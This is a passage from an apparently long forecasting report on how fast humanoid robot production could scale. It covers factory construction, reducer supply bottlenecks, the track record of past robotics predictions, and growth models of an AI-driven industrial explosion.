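The range depends on which cases are comparable, and it leaves out the fastest and slowest, rubber and drones. Rubber started from almost nothing, and even with huge government funding the industry took four years to build. Wartime governments could also order car companies to make tanks, which nobody can do in an ordinary commercial boom. On the other hand, a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have more money and stronger reasons to remove each obstacle. Denain and Rivière don't claim to know whether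 the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Building the factories

Growth can't rise much above the existing trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, and car assembly is mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other manufacturing. Denain and Rivière estimate 6 to 9 months for a new factory in China with an unlimited budget, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant is faster. Ford converted one in Louisville in 8 to 10 months.

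Most of the difficulty is in setting up the production line, where engineers have to install and test precision equipment, develop the process and train workers. A new line also starts slowly. Figure reports that its factory went from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. A line making one robot an hour, day and night, would produce 8,760 a year, so making 10 million a year would take more than 1,100 such lines. *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (Interesting Engineering, 2026) reports that Tesla was still installing its first lines for its humanoid, Optimus, in July 2026, when Elon Musk called it the hardest product the company had ever scaled up.

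Floor space is less of a problem. Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume the true capacity is 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for car plants. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, 40,000 people to build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

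A plant that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in September 2026 gives a similar result. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports an area of 14,000 square meters and a target of more than 10,000 robots a year, or about 0.07 robots per square foot a year. At the planned pace of one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, less than a year of single shifts. The same building could therefore probably make several times as many if it ran day and night and had enough parts. However, UBTECH had confirmed the pace only in simulation and in a very recent start-up.

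### Why reducers set the limit

Most robot parts are plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are the reducers, the joint gearboxes that trade speed for torque. With a 100:1 reducer, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute, with almost 100 times the torque. Denain and Rivière distinguish three kinds:

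- **Planetary reducers**, in which small gears circle a central one, carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs.
- **Cycloidal reducers**, in which a disc rolls around the inside of a ring, are common in elbows.
- **Strain wave reducers**, in which a thin toothed ring flexes against a rigid one, are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

If suppliers make Sᵢ units of part i a year and each robot needs nᵢ of them, the largest possible output is

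N = minᵢ (Sᵢ / nᵢ).

Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at 6 per robot. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, enough for 500,000 humanoids at 4 per robot. The 12 million strain wave reducers are enough for a million humanoids, which implies 12 per robot. Doubling the supply of planetary reducers alone would not increase the number of humanoids that manufacturers could build, because they would still have only enough cycloidal reducers for 500,000.

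| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These limits assume that humanoid makers get the whole world supply, which they won't. The 81,000 four-legged robots built in 2025 needed about 324,000 planetary reducers at 4 each, more than a tenth of the total, and makers of other machines buy reducers too. If humanoid makers got only a fifth of current supply, they could build 100,000 robots a year, less than twice the likely shipments for 2026. Even with the whole supply and no demand shock, they would reach the limit by about the middle of 2028 if output doubled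 every seven months.

The figure of 500,000 is also uncertain because robots differ so much. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, since there is no standard parts list and the supply data are poor. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (humanoid.guide, 2026) shows a design with strain wave reducers in the arms, low-ratio gearing of 5:1 to 10:1 in the legs, and tendons that move the fingers from the forearm. A manufacturer using this design might need quite a different mix of reducers from the one Denain and Rivière assume.

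### Dexterous hands and new suppliers

Denain and Rivière base their calculation on a fairly cheap robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. Tripling the 22 in their basic design would add 44. If all of those were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 of that kind instead of 12, and 12 million a year would be enough for only about 214,000 robots. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing production lines may not be able to make them.

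The first jobs that create large demand for robots may not require such hands. The stowing and packing robots described earlier use grippers, and better control policies have often made up for simple hardware. The supply of hands would limit production most if demand came from work that requires moving objects within the hand, such as wiring or small assembly, for which transfer from simulation is also weakest.

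New suppliers of reducers would loosen the limit. Factories can make reducers without clean rooms and to tolerances of micrometers, whereas computer chips need tolerances of nanometers. Chinese companies are already expanding quickly and accepting lower profits than the established Japanese ones. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with existing plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

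At 5 million humanoids a year, suppliers would also need to make four times as many torque sensors and encoders as they do now, and over three times as many roller screws. The current supply of these parts may be larger than the table shows, since public data on their production are scarce.

Export rules could also make parts harder to get outside China. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese exporters will need licenses for certain powerful robot joints from 29 December 2026. The rule applies only to joints made for controlled robots, such as heavy robot dogs, and excludes nearly all two-legged machines, so its direct effect on humanoid production should be small. Related rules on software, however, cover every kind of legged robot. China's Commerce Ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements, according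 to *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (Xinhua, 2026).

### How many humanoids by the end of 2030

Taking factories and parts into account, Denain and Rivière arrive at lower numbers than wartime growth rates alone would suggest. If the shock comes at the end of 2027, companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth. They give these yearly rates for humanoid production at the end of 2030:

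| Humanoids a year | Denain and Rivière's judgment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer supply grows aggressively and factories open on schedule |
| Over 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

The doubling time has a large effect on when output reaches such levels. Growing from 16,000 a year to 10 million is a 625-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. At six months per doubling, that takes 4.6 years, so output would get there around 2030. At nine months, it takes 7 years, and output would get there around 2032. The three extra months per doubling add more than two years, about as long as it takes to build a new factory in a Western country.

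In Denain and Rivière's scenario, output has to grow from 200,000 to 10 million in three years. That is 5.6 doublings, or one every 6.4 months, which is close to the recent trend. But if output hardly rose in 2028, it would then have to double about every four months, which explains why they treat 10 million as the top of the plausible range.

Even 10 million humanoids a year would add little to the world's labor. The earlier estimate was that a robot working at a third of human speed would do 47 hours of human work a week. If each robot did that much, a year's production would match about 12 million full-time workers, or 0.6% of an illustrative 2 billion people in manual jobs. The fleet would be smaller than a year's production at the final rate, because most of the growth would be recent. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 to 10 million a year, factories would have built only about 7.5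 million humanoids over the three years.

Machines other than humanoids could do some of the work sooner. Le Fil Robotique cites an estimate of 4.66 million industrial robots in service worldwide. Most are already assigned to other work, and many would need cameras and new grippers before they could run a general policy. But factories make 35 times as many robot arms as humanoids. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could produce 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, partly because companies can start making drones in ordinary workshops.

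### What could make production faster

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. They also assume that human engineers and managers direct the whole expansion. This fits their scenario badly, because an AI industry that could suddenly produce a policy for most manual work would probably also have systems able to run much of the engineering.

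Very capable AI could help most where skilled people are the bottleneck. It could redesign a robot to use fewer scarce reducers, find faults in a new production line, or coordinate hundreds of suppliers so that output of all the parts grows together. In the robot-dog experiment described earlier, Claude completed hours of setup work in under ten minutes. Pouring foundations and making machine tools would be harder to speed up because that work is physical. The estimated range is therefore probably too low for a world with such AI. How much too low depends on how far better engineering can shorten the 6 to 9 months that a factory takes.

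Assuming a sudden jump could also overstate the delay. If robots improve gradually, as deployed fleets have so far, manufacturers can add factories and reducer lines while demand grows. They could then have much of the capacity ready by the time robots can do most manual jobs, if investors are willing to pay for it in advance.

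## How past forecasts of robotics fared

Forecasts about robots can be about ability (a robot doing a task for the first time), deployment (customers relying on robots to do it) or production (the number of robots factories build). Forecasters have made different mistakes about each, so the record doesn't show that they are simply too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Holson's household challenge

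In September 2025, Benjie Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* challenged roboticists to get robots to do 15 everyday tasks. At the time, most household robots learned by imitating teleoperated demonstrations, and Holson listed four weaknesses of this method. Operators couldn't feel forces at the robot's wrists, had no sense of touch, and could do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. The movements were also accurate only to about 1 to 3 centimeters. Robots can fold a towel despite all four weaknesses, so Holson thought laundry videos gave a misleading impression of what robots would soon do. He picked tasks that seemed to need a better method.

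To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. The table shows who had done each task by the time he announced a second round a few months later.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a round-knob door: IHMC Robotics | Push through a self-closing door: nobody | Pull open a self-closing door and go through: Physical Intelligence |
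| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang and button a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange without tools: nobody |
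| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Benjie Holson said he had expected robots to win the first bronze medals in his Humanoid Olympics within two months and the hardest tasks to take a year to 18 months. In his original post, he predicted that the dress shirt task would take 3 to 10 years. Robots instead completed nearly all the tasks in three months. Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* that this was about a year and three months faster than he had expected.

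Most of the wins came in one announcement, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company fine-tuned its existing robot foundation model, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. On average, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A version without robot pretraining never succeeded and got 9% of the way on average. Scientific American credits the company with 11 tasks, but that count seems to include peeling an orange, which its robot did with a metal tool, against the rules.

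Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only robots and simple manipulators." He had assumed a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. But Physical Intelligence's robots use cameras close to their fingers to judge force by watching the knife bend and the bread squash. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a longer admission, apparently also Holson's, that he had been wrong to think some tasks needed many-fingered hands or a robot built to get wet.

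Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with the evidence on sim-to-real transfer. Touch and contact are hard to simulate, but that limits robots only if they have to learn contact in a simulator. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on real-world demonstrations instead.

The medals are much weaker evidence about reliability, because one good video is enough to win. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries. Even a robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one in 20 tries. Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock. He now thinks home robots are at least 6 years away, down from at least 15.

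Robots have made some progress on the remaining tasks. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a robot from Star Motion Era (星动纪元) peeled an orange without tools in 1 minute 47 seconds. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) dates the news to April 2026. Holson's second round includes separating an egg yolk, hammering in a nail and putting on a duvet cover. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids broke sprint records in August but still struggled to hammer nails.

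### Laundry and running in a survey of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median forecasts implied that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about 2022, and that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest humans in a 5-kilometer street race by about 2028.

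The laundry forecast was at least four years too early. Sunday Robotics' machine folds about 99% of garments correctly, but one of the best documented folding robots, DYNA's napkin folder, worked at about 60% of human speed.

The forecast for running probably set too late a date. The humanoid that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged a pace that would cover 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. But it had a premapped course and a crew of handlers, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026).

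These two errors match the pattern in the transfer experiments, where robots learned to run more easily than they learned to handle soft objects. The survey's forecasts for mathematics were much further off. Respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals only around 2060, nearly four decades after they expected it to fold laundry. AI systems can already prove such theorems, but robots still haven't clearly matched a shop employee at folding clothes.

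### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Tesla has set many public targets for its humanoid, Optimus, and has missed nearly all of those now due.

| Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of robots in factories | End of 2023 | Missed |
| About 10,000 built, later at least 5,000, then 2,000 | End of 2025 | A few hundred built |
| Third-generation robot unveiled | March 2026 | Delayed |
| Deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Open |

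The first and third rows come from New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)*. Electrek reports Elon Musk's January forecast of roughly 10,000 robots for 2025. Sun (2025) describes the lower goals that followed, citing The Information's report that Tesla gave up on building thousands that year. Particle.news' *Tesla's Optimus Robot Output Hits Only Hundreds, Missing 5,000-Unit Target* (2025) gives the actual output, which was more than 90% below even the goal of 5,000. Electrek also reports that Musk said in January 2026 that none of the robots was doing useful work.

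Tesla was already installing its first production lines for the Optimus robot in October 2025 (Axios, *Tesla posts record revenue but profit falls short*, 2025), and production began a year later (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). The first line, in Fremont, California, is designed to make a million robots a year, but Tesla gave no figure for actual output. Musk said that making 20,000 a week, which would match that capacity, was at least a year away and that nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027. Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks and generate training data, so many of the early machines may add no labor.

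Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, reports that Musk still expects a useful robot at scale in the last quarter of 2027, but gives no number. Since 2022, Tesla has nearly always said its robots were one or two years away.

Hands have caused much of the delay. According to Sun, Tesla's staff told Musk in mid-2025 that they could build 2,000 robots, but that the robots would not be very useful because of problems with their hands. More than a year later, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the remaining obstacles.

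Tesla's record is a poor guide to the whole industry's output, however. Manufacturers worldwide built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, more than Musk had forecast for Tesla alone. The Chinese company AGIBOT (2026) announced its 10,000th robot in March 2026, though its range also includes four-legged and cleaning machines. Musk's forecasts were badly wrong about Tesla and about useful work, but manufacturers were able to build humanoids in the thousands.

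### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, published a list of predictions with dates attached. He has promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give the earliest year in which something could happen. The table shows the predictions most relevant to physical automation.

| Prediction | Not before | Outcome by late 2026 |
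|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in October 2020, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis that can stop anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | Available in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Open |
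| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | 2025 | None by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His most overly pessimistic prediction was about taxis that stop anywhere. He acknowledges that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years before the earliest date he had predicted, but he doesn't fully count it because people help the cars remotely.

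The objection that robotaxis rely on human help is weaker than it was. Brooks wrote that people were believed to step in every few miles, but Waymo's California cars now need remote help only about once every 206 miles. In a forecast of how much labor robots can replace, a taxi that needs so little help should count as nearly driverless.

The form of the predictions also makes them hard to get wrong. "Not before 2030" is correct if the event happens in 2031 or never. Brooks's score is good evidence that he seldom underestimated progress, but it doesn't show that he can predict when something will happen. He also chose the predictions and judges them himself. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, he counted several as correct before their dates, including that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large cities before 2028. He is probably right, since Waymo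 served 14 cities in September 2026, but more than a year remains.

The executives Brooks was arguing against did far worse. He tracks 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that companies made around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

### Whether robotics shows the same bias as AI

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in general. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

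Recent forecasts of what robots can do show the same bias. Holson, an expert, expected the hardest tasks to take several times as long as they did. Companies' forecasts of deployment and production, by contrast, have mostly been too optimistic. Todd's company leaders were slightly too optimistic about AI, but Tesla missed its robot targets by more than 90%, and none of the car executives' predictions came true by their deadlines.

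A plausible reason is that a new AI model can reach millions of users within days, while a new robot skill must first become reliable and then can spread only as hardware becomes available. Companies also have a motive to announce early dates because they need investors. Brooks told Scientific American that people tend to overestimate a robot's other abilities after seeing it do one thing well.

The sample is far too small and selective to give a correction factor. It consists mainly of one challenge, two survey questions, one company's targets and one skeptic's self-scored list. Physical Intelligence's ten valid wins in Holson's challenge all came from fine-tuning the same model, so they are closer to one surprise than to ten. The forecasts that proved too early mostly predate robot foundation models, and deployment may speed up now that developers have them. For now, a forecaster has good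 reason to expect first demonstrations sooner than experts do and to discount companies' delivery dates heavily.

### Forecasts still open

In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki (2026) wrote that by the end of 2026, now weeks away, robots could handle objects at human speed and with at least 90% general reliability in the real world. He acknowledged that robots had reached neither that speed nor that reliability at the time, and that the available tests were primitive.

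The forecast looks very likely to fail. Figure's robot worked slowly in unfamiliar homes and completed only 56% of its chores, while Generalist's 99% success rate was on jobs the company had chosen and trained its model for.

Rintamaki was more accurate about the data. He thought developers could expand some sources more than a hundredfold during the year, starting from the 900 hours of first-person video that the robotics company 1X had used. Figure now collects a hundred times that amount, 90,000 hours, in about two days. At the exponent of 0.3 from the scaling studies, a hundredfold increase in data cuts errors only to about a quarter of their previous level, so he could still be too optimistic about reliability.

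Other forecasts can't be judged yet. Holson's range for the dress shirt is 2028 to 2035. The chief executive of Boston Dynamics said in early 2026 that robots might enter homes in five to ten years, according to the newsletter that reprinted Holson's admission. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but "pathetic" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether he was right.

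Brooks also cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots. Even if production grew as fast as Epoch AI considers plausible, factories worldwide would have built only about 7.5 million by then.

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière released a set of robotics questions with the crowd-forecasting site Metaculus. The questions have deadlines and rules for deciding the answer, so they should eventually test forecasters more fairly than a collection of memorable hits and misses.

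## Growth models and the speed of takeoff

The production estimates above assume that people build and run the factories. On that assumption, even 10 million humanoids a year would add less than 1% to the world's manual labor. Researchers use growth models to estimate what could happen later, once robots and automated factories can make more of themselves.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains why growth would speed up. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can produce about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. Today, companies can reinvest their output in tools and factories but not in workers, so extra machines soon have nobody to run them. If companies could build workers too, all three could keep expanding together.

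### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of an industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note.

The industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe starts with AI-directed human labor. Manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them in real time, redesign production and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about 2 times as productive and companies about 3 times as productive. Office workers moving to manual jobs would add another factor of 2. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round to 10. They think this one-time gain could come within a few years, according to the summary of *The Industrial Explosion*.

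The factor of 3 for better-run companies looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of growth calculations, cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from causes that AI could remove, such as poor management. That implies a gain of roughly 17%, which would reduce Davidson and Hadshar's total from 12 to under 5. Doubling the number of manual workers would also add little without machines for them to use.

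In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would probably make all its own parts and machines, rather than a single robot copying itself.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought takes this as evidence that industrial doubling times of days or weeks are physically possible. Nobody has built such machines, so a forecast for the next decade or two depends mostly on how fast ordinary robot factories could double.

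### How soon a robot repays its cost

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. In both, they assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that robot hardware stays as it is today.

One way is to calculate how long a humanoid takes to earn the price of another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work day and night, which triples its output, and AI could direct it as well as the most productive workers, which doubles it again. The robot then produces $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, the payback time is

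T = 100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months.

This is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. A company that expects to use a factory for 10 years can spread the cost over 10 years of robots. If the number of robots has to double every year, the new factories have to pay for themselves in one year, so the charge per robot is ten times as high. The condition for breaking even becomes

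V · T = M + F · (10 / T),

where V is the value of a robot's work per year, F is the part of its price that pays for the factory, and M is the rest of the price. If F and M are each $50,000, an illustrative split, T is about a year and a half. If the factory's share is anywhere between a fifth and all of the price, T is between 1.1 and 2.0 years, in line with Forethought's estimate of 1 to 2 years.

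Building times lead to a similar range. Companies usually take one to two years to build a factory, and they would have to finish one in weeks to double the number of robots in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the estimate to about a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price today.

### How soon a factory repays its cost

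Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on their other method, which divides the value of a factory's buildings and machines by the value it adds each year. For US manufacturing in 2022, they give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, a ratio of 2.1 years.

Both figures should be in trillions, though the mistake doesn't affect their ratio. *U.S. Production*, from the US standards agency NIST, puts manufacturing value added at $2.9 trillion in 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts all private nonresidential assets at $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022. Manufacturing's $5.4 trillion would be 16% of that, which is plausible.

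The doubling time is also shorter than the payback time, because new factories can start producing before the whole stock has doubled. With continuous reinvestment, it is ln 2, or 0.69, times the payback time, which gives 1.4 years. If 7% of the capital wore out each year, an illustrative rate, the doubling time would be 1.7 years.

The calculation leaves out wages, which are roughly half the cost of making physical capital. Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this omission, and expects better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a further factor of 2 to 4. The resulting doubling time is again about a year or less. However, the note ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years", and the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

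Manufacturers currently reinvest only a small part of their output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* reports that they spent $219 billion on factory buildings in 2025, which is less than 8% of the value they added. But this spending can rise quickly. It nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

### A model of the whole economy

Robots and factories also need steel, electricity and machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) accounts for these with US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. This agrees with Forethought's estimate, but the two are not fully independent, because Davidson and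 Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method based on factory capital.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the same analysis in more detail. It looks for the largest growth rate g at which every industry can supply what the others need:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x is the list of industries' outputs, A gives the materials and services they use up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and K the capital they need for each unit of yearly output. The doubling time is ln 2 / g. The table shows how the doubling time changes as the calculation becomes more realistic, with factories running day and night except for necessary downtime.

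| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New factories and equipment take time to start working | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These rates apply to an economy already organized for growth. The United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery for that, and it would need years to change. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, if construction delays last half a year and the economy saves half its output, energy output (a rough measure of the economy's size) takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. So even if full automation became possible tomorrow, the first few years would look more like an investment boom than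 an explosion.

### How experience speeds growth up

Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. An *experience curve* describes this as

cost = c · Q^(−b),

where Q is the total number of units ever made, c is a constant and b sets how fast the cost falls. Solar panels became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, which corresponds to a b of 0.32 and means that the cost halves after about three doublings. Forethought collects estimates for other sectors:

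| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemical industries | 1 to 10 |
| Energy industries | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

If everything needed for growth costs half as much, the same output buys twice as much new capacity, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings, the number of robots grows a thousandfold (ten doublings) in 4.4 years, instead of the 10 years it would take at a constant growth rate. If costs halve only after every five doublings, it takes 5.8 years. The pattern has to break down at some point, because in the first case output would become infinite before the end of the fifth year.

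The acceleration requires factories, mines and power plants to become cheaper, as well as robots. Companies have made so few humanoids that cumulative production can double many times in a few years. They have been building steel mills and power plants for more than a century, so the economy would have to grow a great deal to double that cumulative production even once. Cheap robots alone would speed up growth only slightly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots and computing free shortens the doubling time from 0.88 to about 0.82 years.

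### Whether AI could control existing machines

The assumption that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies is not true of today's robots. Figure's humanoid, for example, completed 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. Forecasts depend heavily on whether this shortfall comes from the software, which could improve suddenly, or from the hardware.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even perfect software would leave many human tasks out of reach. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands the article cites have 17 and 94 sensors. An average man can lift 20 kilograms with one hand, but the Shadow hand, the type OpenAI used to solve a Rubik's cube, can carry only 4 kilograms. Electric motors also work badly at small sizes. Researchers funded by the British agency ARIA are trying to build electronic skin, artificial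 muscles and joints that need fewer gearboxes.

AI could suggest materials and designs for this work, but engineers would still have to make and test prototypes. Simulation is a poor way to find out how a sensor holds up after a month of hard use. AI would reduce the number of test rounds, but each would still take time.

A reader replied under the article that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need new robots, because people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled machine in hours and an AI with much greater abilities should manage it too. Binder makes a similar case from history. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In the online discussion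 *Once robots can do physical jobs*, one participant describes a remote-controlled robot built by students that emptied a dishwasher, made a bed, and washed and folded laundry. Its parts cost about $30,000, or $20,000 without the operator's controls.

The reply is convincing for many kinds of work. Holson's challenge also showed that robots with cameras and simple grippers could do jobs he had thought needed a sense of touch. But these examples show only that a machine can do a job, not that it can work fast enough to pay for itself. The reply also assumes an AI that can control a machine in real time, whereas the general models in Anthropic's tests needed the simulation paused while they decided what to do.

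Durability is another problem that better control might not solve. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, debate when AI systems could maintain and expand their own infrastructure without people. Lee points out that a robot isn't economical if its elbow motor wears out after a week. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. Cotra thinks robots' minds are a bigger limit than their bodies and considers self-sufficient AI more likely than not within 10 years.

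A trial could settle part of this dispute. Skilled operators could try to do every job in a robot factory by remotely controlling today's robots. If they succeeded at nearly all of them, even slowly, better software might be enough to start an industrial explosion. Any jobs they couldn't do would show which hardware still needed work.

### A billion robots a year from car factories

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates how many robots the world could build if robots could replace manual workers. Car companies make about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each. If their factories could turn half of that mass into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

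A thousandfold increase in production would also lower the price from $100,000 to $10,000, if robots followed the same experience curve as solar panels. A $10,000 robot that ran continuously for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, and Todd doubles this to allow for maintenance.

Participants in *Once robots can do physical jobs* objected that a kilogram of robot contains far more joints and motors than a kilogram of car, and that a billion robots a year might need ten times the world's current lithium production. Todd agreed that the extra complexity could change his estimate by a factor of two, but said he only meant it to be right to within a factor of ten.

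Another participant compared a robot to a car driven 20 hours a day, which would cover about a million miles in three years instead of the usual 45,000. At that rate, yearly maintenance might cost 220% of the purchase price. Todd accepted that his hardware costs could be too low by a factor of two. Taken literally, the comparison gives nearly $3 an hour for a $10,000 robot, almost four times Todd's figure. That is still far below a human wage, so the objection weakens the claim that robots would need few people to maintain them more than it weakens the case for buying them.

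The number of robots is harder to defend than their price. Denain and Rivière found that current supplies of gearboxes would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and a car factory's capacity to process steel doesn't help to make small precision gears. US fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the Second World War. At that rate, annual output would rise from this year's likely 54,000 humanoids to a billion in about nine and a half years. Todd thinks that superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could make the expansion about five times faster, which would shorten it to about two years. Neither he nor the other participants had direct evidence for such a large speed-up.

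### Why many economists expect slower growth

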